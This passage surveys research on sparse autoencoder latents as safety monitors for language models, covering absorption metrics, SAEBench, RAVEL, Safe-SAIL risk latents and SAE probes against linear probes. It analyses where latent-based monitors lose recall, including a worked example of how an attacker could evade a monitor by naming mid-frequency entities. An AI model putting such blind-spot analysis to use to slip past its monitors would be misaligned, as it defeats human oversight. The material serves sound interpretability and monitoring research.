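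1. Find the main latents for a letter. Start with the best single latent, and add another whenever it raises the F1 of a small classifier by more than 0.03. For L, the second latent raised it by about 0.08, while for N no addition raised it by even 0.01.
2. Collect the words that the probe classifies correctly but on which every main latent is silent. If a letter has more than 200 such words, take a random 200 and estimate from those.
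3. For each of these words, estimate how much ablating each latent would hurt the model's spelling.
4. Count the word as absorbed if the latent with the largest effect has a cosine above 0.025 with the probe, and its effect exceeds the next largest by at least 1.0.

The absorption rate is then

$$\frac{\text{number of absorbed words}}{\text{number of words with the letter that the probe catches}}$$

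The researchers chose the thresholds by inspecting cases, and they report that a required lead anywhere from 0.5 to 3.0 would work about as well. The cosine requirement is only a weak filter. About one random direction in nine would pass it in Gemma 2 2B's 2,304-dimensional activation space, so most of the evidence comes from the ablation.

Wider and sparser dictionaries had higher absorption rates, and the rate varied greatly from letter to letter. The researchers also found absorption in dictionaries they trained on two other small models, Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen2 0.5B, with both L1 and TopK designs. Absorption appeared in every dictionary they tested, so adjusting width and L0 can reduce the problem but probably can't eliminate it.

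The rate is an underestimate for three known reasons. It doesn't work beyond layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, because by then the model has copied the letter from the word's position to the position where it will answer, and ablating a latent at the word no longer affects the answer. It also excludes cases in which several latents share the missing direction, and cases in which a main latent fires weakly, even if too weakly to trigger an alarm.

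Some misses are not caused by absorption. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) repeats the letter test and also finds more absorption in wider and sparser dictionaries. But in its ReLU dictionaries with an L0 below about 50, the best latents for a letter fired on only 9% to 70% of the words with that letter, and no other latent had absorbed the rest. Those dictionaries had no real latent for the letter, so a classifier has no absorbing latents to add back in, as with feature hedging.

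### SAEBench and its broader score

*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) made absorption one of eight standard tests for dictionaries. The others include tests of reconstruction, how well a language model can predict when a latent fires from the latent's description, and how well a few latents classify labelled concepts. The benchmark comes with more than 200 dictionaries, in seven designs and three widths, trained on Gemma 2 2B and the smaller Pythia-160M.

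When they inspected individual cases, they found that the original absorption rate missed a lot. In some dictionaries, most cases of absorption involved a main latent that still fired weakly, several latents sharing the work, or both. Their revised score drops the ablation and looks only at which latents supply the letter's direction. Let $M$ be the total contribution of the main latents along the probe's direction, and $A$ the total contribution of all other latents that contribute positively. If the probe classifies a word correctly and $M$ is less than the activation's own value along that direction, the word's score is

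$$\frac{A}{A+M}$$

Other words that the probe classifies correctly score 0, and the final result is the average. SAEBench reports one minus this average, so higher is better. For "short", $M$ is zero and the score is 1. In the toy example of partial absorption, where the specific latent supplied 78% of feature 0, the revised score is 0.78, but the original rate wouldn't count the case.

| | Absorption rate | SAEBench score |
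|---|---|---|
| Main latents | All silent | May fire, but fall short |
| Absorbing latents | One, with a clear lead | Any number |
| Minimum cosine with the probe | 0.025 | None, if the contribution is positive |
| Type of evidence | Effect on the model's answer | Share of the letter's direction |
| Layers of Gemma 2 2B | 0 to 17 | All |
| Result for one word | Absorbed or not | Between 0 and 1 |

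These settings are permissive. Suppose the main latent supplies 0.50 of a total of 0.60, and ten unrelated latents each happen to add 0.01. The word then scores $0.10/0.60$, or about 0.17, even though no other latent has taken the main one's place. Small accidental overlaps like these are normal under superposition. They probably don't dominate the published scores, because absorption should then look worse when more latents fire, and Karvonen and colleagues found that it decreased at a high L0. Absorption increased with width in all seven designs, though only slightly in one, so the broader score shows the same two trends as the original rate.

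Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, audited six of the benchmark's measures and found serious problems with two. Both bear on whether a dictionary separates concepts that occur together. One tests whether removing a few latents can stop a classifier from relying on an unwanted association, such as that between gender and profession. On artificial data with known features, this test ranked a perfect dictionary below 11 of 35 trained ones. The other tests whether removing the latents for one class harms only that class's classifier. With 500 latents removed, its score fell as training went on. Chanin did not audit the absorption score because it diagnoses a specific failure rather than measuring general quality.

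### Does the newer score over-report?

Jakub Dvořák's *Does the standard SAE feature-absorption metric over-report?* (August 2026) compared the two approaches on something other than spelling. Dvořák first reproduced the letter result at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, in dictionaries with 16,000 latents. The absorption rate averaged about 3%, but it was 12.7% at an L0 of 22 and 1.0% at an L0 of 445. The same measurement on last letters gave a similar curve.

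The two measures disagreed on the next property, whether a word starts with a capital letter. The contribution-based measure flagged absorption in 12% of 130 candidate words, compared with 3% when a random direction replaced the one for capitalization. The ablation-based measure found none in 727 candidates on Gemma 2 2B and none in 273 on Gemma 2 9B. Dvořák concludes that the contribution-based measure, the newer of the two, appears to over-report absorption.

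The controls rule out some simple explanations for the zero. Gemma 2 9B answered the capitalization question correctly 91% of the time, so the zero doesn't come from an inability to do the task. At the same layer, the ablation measure detected absorption for spelling at a rate of 4.5%, and it still detected some when Dvořák made the spelling task hard enough to lower accuracy to about 90%.

However, the evidence for over-reporting is thin. Twelve percent of 130 is about 16 words, and the 95% confidence interval (7.7% to 19.1%) slightly overlaps the one for the random direction (1.4% to 8.1%). Dvořák also tried other properties, such as common suffixes, but each had only 9 to 33 candidates, too few to be very informative. All the dictionaries came from Gemma Scope. The audit's contribution measure is also based on a single dominant latent, while the published SAEBench score adds up any number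 of latents, so the result doesn't transfer directly to that score.

More importantly, a disagreement between two measures doesn't show which one is wrong. Dvořák suggests that the dictionary spreads capitalization over several latents. If so, the ablation measure would miss any absorption, since it requires one latent to have a clearly larger effect than the others. The audit does show that a measure validated on spelling can behave differently elsewhere, which is a good reason not to treat either number as a general property of a dictionary.

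Someone building a monitor doesn't have to settle this dispute to measure its recall. Both measures are meant to explain why a latent didn't activate, but a missed activation lowers recall whatever the cause. The cause matters later, when they decide whether adding more latents could fix the monitor.

### Do latents fire on texts like their own examples?

All these tests need an already labelled concept. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, avoid needing a label by starting from the latent. For each latent, they collected 15 short passages on which it fires and asked GPT-4.1-mini to write ten new passages of the same kind. The latent's sensitivity is the share of new passages on which it fires. If a latent's examples are all about watermelons, it should fire on new passages about watermelons.

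When the test was applied to a Gemma Scope dictionary with about a million latents, most latents did well. But a latent with a clear meaning doesn't always fire reliably. Of the 1,347 latents that scored at least 0.9 for interpretability, 82 (6%) fired on half of the new passages or fewer, including 23 that fired on a fifth or fewer.

The latent might have failed to activate because the language model wrote poor imitations. To check this, human raters compared passages with a latent's real examples without knowing where each passage came from. They judged 79% of the generated passages that had failed to activate the latent "indistinguishable" from the real examples, compared with 83% of passages that did activate it. The samples were small (62 and 24 passages), but the results make poor imitations an unlikely explanation for most of the failures.

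Average sensitivity fell as dictionaries grew, from between 0.92 and 0.94 for Gemma Scope dictionaries with 65,000 latents to between 0.85 and 0.87 for those with a million. It also fell with width in all seven designs from SAEBench. At a fixed width, sensitivity was higher when L0 was higher, which matches the pattern for recall in the letter test.

In early trials, Tian and colleagues also gave the language model an automatically written description of the latent, and the new passages then activated the latent less often. They think such descriptions are sometimes too general. A monitor chosen by its description could therefore cover less than the description suggests.

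These numbers probably overstate how well dictionaries would do on rare concepts that depend on context. The study excluded latents that fired too rarely to provide 15 examples in two million tokens, and latents that often stopped firing when the researchers shortened the passage. Together, these filters removed 51% of the latents in the 65,000-latent dictionaries and 79% in the largest ones. A latent for a harmful purpose could easily fail both filters, since it would be rare and might depend on text much earlier in the conversation.

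High sensitivity also doesn't guarantee high recall for a general concept, because the new passages imitate cases that the latent already catches. For latent 6510, they would contain many different S words but rarely "short", so the latent could score close to 1 even though it misses "short". A latent for "blue square" could get a perfect score and still miss every other blue shape. The sensitivity test can show that a latent is unreliable on passages like those it already catches, but the test isn't designed to find other kinds of passages that the latent misses.

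### How far spelling carries over to safety

First letters are the purest kind of implied attribute, because "short" starts with S in every context. The result should therefore carry over best to safety attributes that an entity nearly always has, such as a nerve agent's connection to weapons.

The spelling result is only indirect evidence about detecting a harmful purpose that sometimes, but not always, accompanies an ordinary chemical. A word's first letter is also unusually easy to study because it belongs to a single token, the model represents it well, and a linear probe can find it. A harmful purpose may emerge over several sentences and may not correspond to one direction.

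There is some evidence that context can also switch off latents outside spelling tasks. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) reports that adding an adjective to a noun can switch off many of the latents that the noun activates alone. If latents worked like a list of properties, the more specific phrase would keep the noun's latents and add others. The result suggests that testing a latent on an entity by itself is a poor way to predict whether it will fire when the entity appears in a longer description. It doesn't show that absorption is the cause, or that a monitor would need the lost latents.

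Finding such gaps is harder for safety concepts because the labels are missing. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) extends the letter test to families of concepts, but the test still requires knowing which examples belong to each family. The LessWrong post *looking for feature absorption automatically* gives the example of a latent that seems to track deceptive behaviour but misses it on Mondays. Nobody would think to test for an exception like that or would have guessed that "short" was one.

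The post describes an attempt to find these exceptions without labels. If one latent has absorbed part of another, the two should never fire together, but ablating either should have similar effects on the latents of a dictionary at a later layer. The researchers searched Gemma 2 2B for such pairs using about a million prompts. Some pairs were unrelated, some did fire together once a person wrote a suitable prompt, and others were two latents for single words, such as "Barack" and "Obama". Pairs that looked like real absorption appeared at both ends of the similarity scale, so the method could not distinguish them from the rest.

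## Albert Einstein, cities and named risks: attributes stored inside entity latents

A word's first letter is a single attribute of a single token, but people, places and organisations have many attributes at once, and these are closer to what a safety monitor looks for. Albert Einstein was a famous physicist from Germany, and a dictionary can represent all of that with one latent for Einstein. The "physicist" latent may then not fire on Einstein, so a monitor that relies on it would miss him.

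### One San Francisco latent becomes eleven

Templeton and colleagues trained their three dictionaries on the same layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, so they could compare how each represents the same place. The dictionary with 1 million latents has one latent for San Francisco. The one with 4 million has two latents in its place, and the one with 34 million has eleven, each for something more specific. This is called feature splitting, where several narrow latents in a larger dictionary replace a general latent in a smaller one.

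In the largest dictionary, latents with related meanings tend to have similar decoder directions. The latents close to the one for the Golden Gate Bridge include those for Alcatraz and the Presidio, which are also in San Francisco. The latents for Lake Tahoe and Yosemite are less similar, and those for tourist attractions in other countries are less similar still. Similar directions share a component, so the latents for the San Francisco landmarks may all contain a common "San Francisco" direction.

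Splitting a latent doesn't have to lower a monitor's recall if someone finds all eleven latents and they still cover everything the original one did. The same is true of the separate latents for upper-case and lower-case L in the spelling tests.

Larger dictionaries also contain latents that didn't split from a latent in a smaller one. Templeton and colleagues found a group of earthquake latents in the two larger dictionaries with no counterpart nearby in the smallest. Leask and colleagues developed a test called stitching to distinguish these new latents from split ones. They add one latent from a larger dictionary to a smaller one and measure the reconstruction error. If the error falls, the latent carries information that the smaller dictionary lacked. If it rises, the latent duplicates information already there and should replace an old latent instead.

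They applied this to dictionaries for GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, with widths from 768 to 98,304. Of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest dictionary, 657 had no close match in the smallest. Adding those 657 latents to the smallest dictionary reduced its error by almost 10%.

Some of the other latents closely matched several latents in the smaller dictionary. These seem to combine the latents they match, as a "blue square" latent would combine "blue" and "square". Ordinary splitting would not produce this pattern, since it turns one latent into many. Entities are natural candidates for combined latents because each entity has many attributes.

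### How common an entity must be to get its own latent

Even a very large dictionary has latents for only some entities. To find out which, Templeton and colleagues gave Claude 3 Sonnet short prompts such as "The physicist Richard Feynman" and took the five latents that fired most strongly on the last token. The model then described each latent, and a person judged whether the description singled out the entity. A latent described as representing "mid-20th century physicists such as Richard Feynman" did not qualify, but one described as representing such physicists, "especially Richard Feynman", barely qualified.

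Claude 3 Sonnet can list every London borough, but the researchers found latents for only about 60% of them in the largest dictionary. They then looked at 100 to 200 single-word names in each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals and foods. How often a name occurred in the training data largely determined whether it had a latent, and the threshold was similar in all four categories. As a rule of thumb, an entity has an even chance of its own latent when

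$$\text{frequency of the entity} \approx \frac{1}{\text{number of latents that ever fire}}$$

The measured threshold was consistently slightly lower than this. The largest dictionary has about 12 million latents that ever fire, so an entity needs to appear roughly once in 12 million tokens. By this rule, an entity that appears once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with about a billion latents that fire.

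The rule is approximate. The researchers counted names by searching for the exact word, which produces errors such as counting the verb "lead" as the metal. The dictionaries and the language model were also trained on similar data, so it isn't clear whether a rare entity lacks a latent because it seldom appeared in the dictionary's training data or because the model represents it poorly.

A dictionary can represent an entity without having a latent for it. Templeton and colleagues point out that latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together be enough to identify New York City. A dictionary has to use general latents like these when it has no latent for the entity itself, which is more likely when the entity is obscure. If entity latents do absorb general attributes, a monitor that reads general latents should do better on obscure entities than on famous ones.

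### What the Einstein latent contains

An entity latent can only absorb an attribute if its decoder direction includes the attribute's direction. Leask and colleagues looked for this by training a second dictionary, which they call a meta-SAE, on the decoder directions of the first. The meta-SAE rebuilds each latent's decoder direction from a few "meta-latents":

$$d_{\text{Einstein}} \approx g_1 m_1 + g_2 m_2 + \dots$$

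Here $m_j$ is the direction of meta-latent $j$ and $g_j$ is how much of it the Einstein latent contains.

The first dictionary was trained on layer 8 of GPT-2 small and had 49,152 latents. The meta-SAE was trained on that dictionary's decoder directions and had 2,304 meta-latents, using about four on average to represent each latent. The latent for Albert Einstein broke down into meta-latents for science and scientists, famous people, space and astronomy, German, electricity, and words starting with a capital E. The latent for "short" also carried its word's first letter. The rugby latent broke down into meta-latents for sports activities, sports leagues, Ireland, and words starting with R.

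To check that these examples were typical, the researchers gave GPT-4o-mini descriptions of a latent's meta-latents and asked it to choose the latent's own description from five options. It was right 73% of the time over 1,000 latents, compared with 20% for guessing. The meta-latents also resembled latents in an ordinary dictionary of similar size. When they replaced each meta-latent's direction with the closest one from such a dictionary and retrained the encoder, the reconstruction got only slightly worse. Latents in the large dictionary therefore seem to be partly combinations of latents that a smaller dictionary represents separately.

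The meta-SAE results are good evidence that many latents are not atomic, meaning they can be broken down into simpler parts. They also mean that when the Einstein latent fires, it adds some of the "science" direction to the reconstruction. However, the meta-SAE works only on decoder directions, so it can't show which latents fire on a given text. A general science latent might fire alongside the Einstein latent, in which case a monitor for science would still work.

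The breakdown is also incomplete, since the meta-SAE explained 55% of the variance in the decoder directions. Some of the rest may be specific to each entity, because "famous", "German" and "scientist" do not distinguish Einstein from Max Planck. The meta-latents could also be combinations themselves, because a meta-SAE is trained for sparsity like any other SAE. Leask and colleagues do not claim to have found the model's basic units.

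Leask and colleagues tested whether the best single latent for a general concept gets worse as dictionary width increases, as it should if large dictionaries steadily lose their general latents. On eight classification datasets, including the sentiment of product reviews and the language of a text, they found no such pattern, as some results improved with width and others didn't. The datasets cover properties of whole texts rather than attributes of particular entities, so the results are weak evidence about whether large dictionaries keep a general latent for physicists.

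### RAVEL: changing one attribute and keeping the rest

A more direct test is to try to change one attribute of an entity without changing the others. *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark for this, with 3,552 cities, 928 Nobel laureates and three other types of entity. Cities have attributes such as country, continent and language, and laureates have attributes such as field, gender and country of birth.

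To test whether some set of latents holds the continent of a city:

1. Run the model on "Paris is in the continent of" and on "Tokyo is a large city", and record the latents at each city's name.
2. In the Paris prompt, replace the values of the chosen latents with their values for Tokyo, decode the result, and let the model continue.
3. Check whether the model now answers "Asia".
4. Make the same replacement in "People in Paris speak" and check whether the model still answers "French".

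The Cause score is the share of replacements that change the intended attribute to the second entity's value. The Isolation score is the share that leave the other attributes unchanged, averaged over those attributes. The overall score is

$$\text{Disentangle} = \frac{\text{Cause} + \text{Isolation}}{2}$$

If one Paris latent holds everything the dictionary represents about Paris, no choice of latents can do well on both Cause and Isolation. Replacing that latent changes the language along with the continent, and leaving it alone changes neither. Replacing nothing gives a Cause score near 0 and an Isolation score near 100%, so a method can get a combined score of about 50% without having any effect.

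Huang and colleagues compared several methods on Meta's Llama2-7B. They tested the methods separately on entities absent from the training data and on new wordings about familiar entities.

| What the method replaces | New entities | New wordings |
|---|---|---|
| The whole activation | 40.5% | 39.5% |
| SAE latents that predict the attribute | 48.6% | 46.8% |
| Directions found by a supervised probe | 48.8% | 50.9% |
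| Directions trained to change the attribute | 56.5% | 57.3% |
| The same, also trained to preserve the others | 60.1% | 65.6% |

The dictionary did no better than an intervention with no effect. But the supervised probe did hardly any better, and the comparison put the dictionary at a disadvantage in two ways. The researchers picked its latents with a classifier that predicts the attribute, and the best latents for predicting an attribute are not necessarily the best for changing it. The SAE's reconstruction error can also disturb the model's answer, while the other methods avoid this error because their transformations are exactly reversible.

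Every supervised method had trouble separating a city's country from its language, and its latitude from its longitude. A low score for such a pair may therefore mean that the model doesn't keep the two attributes apart, rather than that there is a flaw in the dictionary.

### Later results with public dictionaries

In *Evaluating Open-Source Sparse Autoencoders on Disentangling Factual Knowledge in GPT-2 Small*, also from 2024, Chaudhary and Geiger tested whether four public dictionaries separate a city's country from its continent. They used only 40 cities that GPT-2 small could place correctly, all with single-token names. They chose the latents more fairly, by training a mask to select the ones that best produce the desired change.

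Directions trained for the task scored about 95% in GPT-2's early layers, so the model keeps country and continent largely separate. The raw activation values, used without a dictionary, scored about 70%. The best dictionary, from OpenAI, matched that baseline, and the other three scored lower.

The details suggest that even the 70% result involved little separation of country from continent. With OpenAI's dictionary at layer 1, edits meant to change only a city's country changed it in 95% of cases, but left the continent the same in only 51%. Edits meant to change only the continent changed it in 49% of cases and left the country the same in 97%. If about half of the city pairs were on the same continent, replacing all the information about the city in the first case and none in the second would give roughly these numbers.

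Poor reconstruction was also a serious problem. When the layer 1 activation was passed through one of the dictionaries, with no replacement, the model could answer almost none of the questions. The dictionaries are old and the model is weak, so this result is mainly of historical interest.

Karvonen and colleagues later included RAVEL in SAEBench, using much better dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B. They tested the 500 cities and laureates that the model recalled most accurately, with three attributes for each type. They selected latents with a mask trained on 7,000 examples, half for changing the target attribute and half for preserving the others. Supervised directions scored 0.87 in this setup, so the attributes are mostly separable in Gemma 2 2B.

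The Matryoshka design did best at the usual sparsity levels. It trains nested dictionaries of several sizes together, which encourages them to keep general latents. The original ReLU design did worst. Scores also rose with L0, the number of active latents per token, and were particularly high when it exceeded 400. Karvonen and colleagues suspect that a tight limit on active latents forces several concepts into one latent, as would happen if entity latents took over general attributes. On SAEBench's separation tests overall, the Matryoshka design improved as width increased, while most other designs got worse.

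RAVEL scores are limited evidence of how well a monitor will work. Karvonen and colleagues note that changing a few important latents can be enough to change an answer even when the concept is spread over many others, so a good score doesn't guarantee that those few latents hold the whole concept. A monitor could also work despite a poor score, because it only has to detect an attribute, not change it. For example, an SAE probe could detect "in Europe" by adding up the latents for individual European cities, even if the dictionary has no latent for Europe.

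### Named risks and general risks in Safe-SAIL

A safety monitor needs latents for risks rather than for convenient test cases such as cities. In *Safe-SAIL*, Weng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) collected 1,758 risk latents for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open model from Alibaba. They trained dictionaries at layers 0, 8, 17, 26 and 35, and had a language model describe the latents related to pornography, politics, violence and terrorism.

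They grouped the latents by type of risk, not by whether each one responds to a named entity or a general concept, but the labels give some idea of that division. Among the adult-content latents shown for layer 17, one is labelled "general adult content", but most cover a narrower area, such as website addresses, platforms, slang for sex workers or Chinese adult titles. None of these labels names a single website, so the typical latent is narrower than a risk category but broader than one entity.

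The way Weng and colleagues selected latents partly explains this. For each harmful query, a language model wrote a second version without the harmful concept, keeping everything else as similar as possible. A latent entered the collection if at least about 75% of the queries that activated it were harmful and it fired on more than 20% of the harmful queries in a category. The researchers set the recall requirement low because they expected each latent to cover only part of a category. A monitor that uses one latent from the collection could therefore miss nearly 80% of the harmful queries in its category. But even 20% is too high for most single entities. A latent for one website would qualify only if that site appeared in more than a fifth of a category's harmful queries, so the collection probably contains fewer entity latents than the dictionaries do.

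The number of safety latents also depended heavily on sparsity. These are the counts for dictionaries of the same width at layer 17, trained on the output of one of the layer's components:

| Active latents per token | Safety latents found |
|---|---|
| 20 | 366 |
| 200 | 1,160 |
| 500 | 775 |
| 1,000 | 264 |
| 2,000 | 0 |

According to Weng and colleagues, the few risk-related latents that remain in dictionaries with many active latents tend to capture the general idea of a risk, while the dictionary with 200 active latents gives the most detailed picture. This detail is useful to a researcher studying the model, but a monitor for the whole category might do better with fewer, broader latents. The descriptions of the detailed latents were also less accurate. The correlation between real activations and those predicted from a description averaged 0.29 at 200 active latents and 0.38 at 1,000.

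In one case study, researchers traced a request about selling a child through the model's layers. Early latents responded to individual words such as "child" and "sell", and later ones to the situation as a whole and then to concepts such as sexual exploitation, after which the model refused. This suggests placing a monitor that detects harmful purposes in the later layers, although a handful of case studies can't establish a general rule. When the model received a harmful request in Hindi, the later latents fired weakly or not at all, and the model failed to refuse. The model itself seems not to have understood the request, so a better dictionary probably would not have helped.

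To test named entities directly, Weng and colleagues asked the model about the main function of 20 pornographic websites, giving only each site's address and running each question 50 times. They tracked three latents for adult content, one at layer 26 and two at layer 17. The latent at layer 26 seemed to follow what the model had learned about a site, and it barely fired on ordinary websites or on most invented addresses that looked pornographic. The two at layer 17 responded more to how an address was written.

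The exception was onlyfans.com, which the model confidently described as an adult site even though all three latents barely activated. This resembles the missing activation on "short", and a very well-known site is the kind of entity that would have its own latent. Weng and colleagues suggest that the model either relies on latents they were not tracking or associates the site only weakly with explicit content. The second explanation is plausible because the site also hosts other material. An ablation like the one on "short" could help decide between the two, but Weng and colleagues did not report one.

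### A general latent that misses the 50 commonest entities

A constructed example shows how much a monitor could lose if common entities absorb an attribute. Suppose that 200 entities all have the attribute, and that their frequencies follow Zipf's law, a common pattern in language in which the entity of rank $r$ appears in proportion to $1/r$. The share of all cases that involve this entity is then

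$$\frac{1/r}{H_{200}}, \qquad H_n = 1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{3} + \dots + \tfrac{1}{n}, \qquad H_{200} \approx 5.88$$

The commonest entity accounts for 17% of the cases, and the least common for less than 0.1%.

Now suppose that the 50 commonest entities are frequent enough to have their own latents, and that each of these latents has fully absorbed the attribute. The general latent fires only on the other 150 entities, so its recall is

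$$\frac{H_{200} - H_{50}}{H_{200}} \approx \frac{5.88 - 4.50}{5.88} \approx 23\%$$

A test set with one example per entity could hide this. The general latent would catch 150 of the 200 examples and appear to have a recall of 75%. Its recall in use is much lower because it misses the entities people mention most.

An obvious repair is to raise the alarm when either the general latent or one of the commonest entity latents fires. With the top 15 entity latents added, recall becomes

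$$\frac{(H_{200} - H_{50}) + H_{15}}{H_{200}} \approx \frac{1.38 + 3.32}{5.88} \approx 80\%$$

| Rank of entity | Share of cases (rounded) | General latent only | With 15 entity latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 15 | 56% | Missed | Caught |
| 16 to 50 | 20% | Missed | Missed |
| 51 to 200 | 23% | Caught | Caught |

The remaining misses all involve the 35 entities ranked 16 to 50, which are too common for the general latent to cover but not common enough to be on the list. The monitor misses every case involving these entities, so an attacker who noticed this could evade it by using one of them.

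Extending the list brings diminishing gains. Recall reaches 90% with 28 entity latents and 95% with 38, and only the full list of 50 closes the gap. The list also has to be updated when the dictionary changes. By the rule of thumb from Claude 3 Sonnet, a dictionary with twice as many working latents would have separate latents for the 100 most common entities. If these also absorbed the attribute, the general latent's recall would fall to 12%, and the old list would leave a larger gap.

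Full absorption by every common entity is a strong assumption. In the spelling tests on Gemma 2, absorption usually affected a small share of words, and a general latent often still fired weakly. The example is therefore more useful for showing where misses would occur than for estimating how many there would be.

### Why the repair fails for harmful purposes

Adding entity latents works in this example because the attribute is always true of the entity, just as Einstein is always a physicist. Suppose instead that the 200 entities are ordinary chemicals and that 5% of the requests about each one have a harmful purpose, so 5,000 out of 100,000 requests are harmful. For simplicity, assume that the general latent for harmful purpose again misses requests about the 50 most common chemicals and raises no false alarms. It then catches about 1,170 of the harmful requests.

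The 15 commonest chemicals account for about 56,450 requests, and their latents fire on all of them. About 2,820 of those requests are harmful and the other 53,630 are not. The repaired monitor still has a recall of 80%, but its precision is

$$\frac{1{,}170 + 2{,}820}{1{,}170 + 56{,}450} \approx 7\%$$

More than nine out of ten alarms are false. Raising the threshold on the chemical latents won't help much, because their values mainly reflect how clearly the text is about the chemical, not what the person wants to do with it.

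A chemical's latent is also unlikely to have absorbed the harmful purpose, because the chemical so often appears without that purpose. If a general latent doesn't fire on harmful requests about common chemicals, there is probably another reason. The dictionary might have a separate composed latent for each chemical in harmful use, or no latent for the purpose.

Composed latents would be a much better repair because they would not activate on harmless mentions of a chemical, such as a question about cleaning a sink. However, a dictionary only learns a composed latent if the combination is common enough in its training text. If a chemical appears once in a million tokens and 5% of those mentions are harmful, the combination appears once in 20 million. By the rule of thumb, the largest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary would probably have a latent for the chemical but not for its harmful use. Training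 on more text about misuse could change this, and Weng and colleagues trained their dictionaries on text about the risks they wanted to find.

A classifier could also combine the chemical's latent with latents that fire on signs of intent, such as questions about avoiding detection. Its training data would need to include both harmful and harmless requests about the same chemicals, much like the paired queries in Safe-SAIL. If nearly all the harmful examples mentioned certain chemicals and the harmless ones didn't, the classifier could do well in training just by learning the chemicals' names.

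## "Living room" in French: dictionary probes against supervised baselines on 113 datasets

A classifier that combines several latents needs labelled examples, and anyone who has those could train a linear probe on the activations instead. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) tests whether the dictionary adds anything when labels are available. The researchers collected 113 yes-or-no tasks and compared SAE probes with ordinary classifiers, first under easy conditions and then under difficult ones, where they expected the dictionary to help.

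### The tasks and the "quiver of arrows"

In many of the tasks, the probe predicts an attribute of an entity, such as whether an athlete plays basketball or a place is in Manhattan. In others, it predicts whether a text contains a certain phrase, whether a tweet is happy, or whether one sentence follows from another. The main experiments used Gemma 2 9B, a larger version of the model in the spelling tests, and its Gemma Scope dictionaries. Each probe used only the layer 20 activation at the last token of the text.

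To build an SAE probe, the researchers followed Tillman and Mossing in choosing the latents whose average activations differed most between positive and negative training examples. They then trained a logistic regression on these latents, with a penalty that pushes most weights to zero. They used 16 latents for a probe that a person could read and 128 for better performance.

The baselines for the SAE probes were five methods trained on the raw activation: logistic regression, logistic regression on a few main directions of variation, nearest neighbours (which copies the labels of the most similar training examples), boosted decision trees, and a small neural network. Plain logistic regression, the linear probe, performed best most often.

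With this many methods, one of them will look good on a test set by luck. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore copied what someone building a probe would do. They picked the method with the highest AUC on held-out validation examples, and only then measured its AUC on the test set. They did this once with the five baselines alone and once with SAE probes added, and took the difference:

$$\Delta = \mathrm{AUC}_{\text{test}}(\text{choice with SAE probes}) - \mathrm{AUC}_{\text{test}}(\text{choice without them})$$

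They call this the "quiver of arrows", since it measures the value of adding one more method to those already available. The value can be negative. Suppose logistic regression scores 0.94 in validation and 0.93 on the test, while an SAE probe scores 0.95 and 0.92. Someone with both options would choose the SAE probe for its higher validation score and lose 0.01 on the test.

The rule slightly disadvantages SAE probes, because offering several of them gives each a chance to get the best validation score by luck. But their average AUC was also lower in a direct comparison. The researchers chose the dictionaries and the number of latents using average test scores, which favoured the SAE probes.

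### Five conditions, no average gain

Like Smith and colleagues, Kantamneni and colleagues expected a probe on a few meaningful latents to fit fewer accidental patterns. They thought this would matter most when training data were scarce or unreliable.

| Condition | What the researchers varied | Effect of the SAE probes |
|---|---|---|
| Ample data | Nothing; up to 1,024 balanced examples | Slightly lower AUC |
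| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | No average gain |
| Class imbalance | 5% to 95% positive examples | No average gain |
| Label noise | Up to half of the training labels flipped | No average gain |
| Covariate shift | Test texts of a different kind, on 8 tasks | Often worse than logistic regression |

With ample data, the rule picked an SAE probe on only 14 of the 113 tasks. It picked SAE probes more often in the harder conditions, on up to 40 tasks, but they did not raise the average there either. Validation doesn't work for the last two conditions because the validation data is also mislabeled or comes from the wrong kind of text, so the researchers compared a single SAE probe with logistic regression. They found the same pattern on Llama 3.1 8B, though they did not repeat the covariate shift test.

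These results reversed the researchers' earlier ones. In a 2024 post on about 60 tasks, Kantamneni and Engels had reported that SAE probes won 35% of comparisons with fewer than 34 training examples, and more than 60% when many labels were wrong. The paper did not repeat the post's label-noise test exactly, because it used a dictionary with 16,000 latents instead of a million. After the paper, the two researchers wrote that SAEs tended to look promising until they tried hard to find a strong baseline.

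In preliminary results, AUC rose on almost every task as the probe received more latents, usually smoothly. If a concept had one reliable latent, most of the gain would come as soon as the probe included it. The smooth rise therefore suggests that the evidence for most of these concepts is spread over many latents, although some of the extra latents may only correlate with the concept. A higher L0 also helped, while dictionary width made little difference.

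Faulty labels are unlikely to explain the gap between SAE probes and linear probes, because it also appears where the labels are perfect. In *SynthSAEBench* (2026), which uses artificial activations with known features, linear probes detected the 4,096 most common features with an average F1 of 0.974, compared with about 0.88 for the best dictionary. However, the linear probes had plenty of labelled data, so this comparison corresponds to the easy condition. *SwordBench* (2026) also found that logistic regression on latents consistently did worse than ordinary linear probes in image models.

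### A latent for living rooms, in English

In three of the covariate-shift tasks, the researchers trained each probe on English examples to detect a phrase ("living room", "social security" or "control group"), then tested it on text translated into another language. In three others, about the gender, nationality and occupation of historical figures, they altered the names or substituted cartoon characters. The last two used harder versions of grammar and entailment tests.

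The best latent for "living room" was number 122774 in a dictionary of 131,000. Its automatic description was "mentions of living rooms or parlors in houses or apartments". The latent had an AUC of 0.99 on English texts but 0.64 on French translations.

Kantamneni and colleagues then had GPT-4o translate the phrase into 15 languages. The latent fired most strongly on the English phrase and did not fire at all on the French translation.

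These AUC values are easier to interpret as recall. If a latent never fires on texts without the phrase and fires on a share $R$ of the texts with it, then

$$\mathrm{AUC} = R + \frac{1-R}{2} = \frac{1+R}{2}$$

because the missed texts tie with the negative ones. Under that assumption, the latent catches 98% of the English cases and 28% of the French ones. (It may catch some French cases because the translated texts use another word for the room, or because surrounding words affect the latent.) If 95% of the relevant texts were in English and 5% in French, overall recall would still be about 94%, and nobody would notice the gap without breaking recall down by language.

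Every mention of a living room is in some language, so the concept appears only in combination. The latent responds to the combination of "living room" and "English", much as a composed latent responds to "blue square". Its description refers only to the room, so someone who chose it by description would expect it to work in French.

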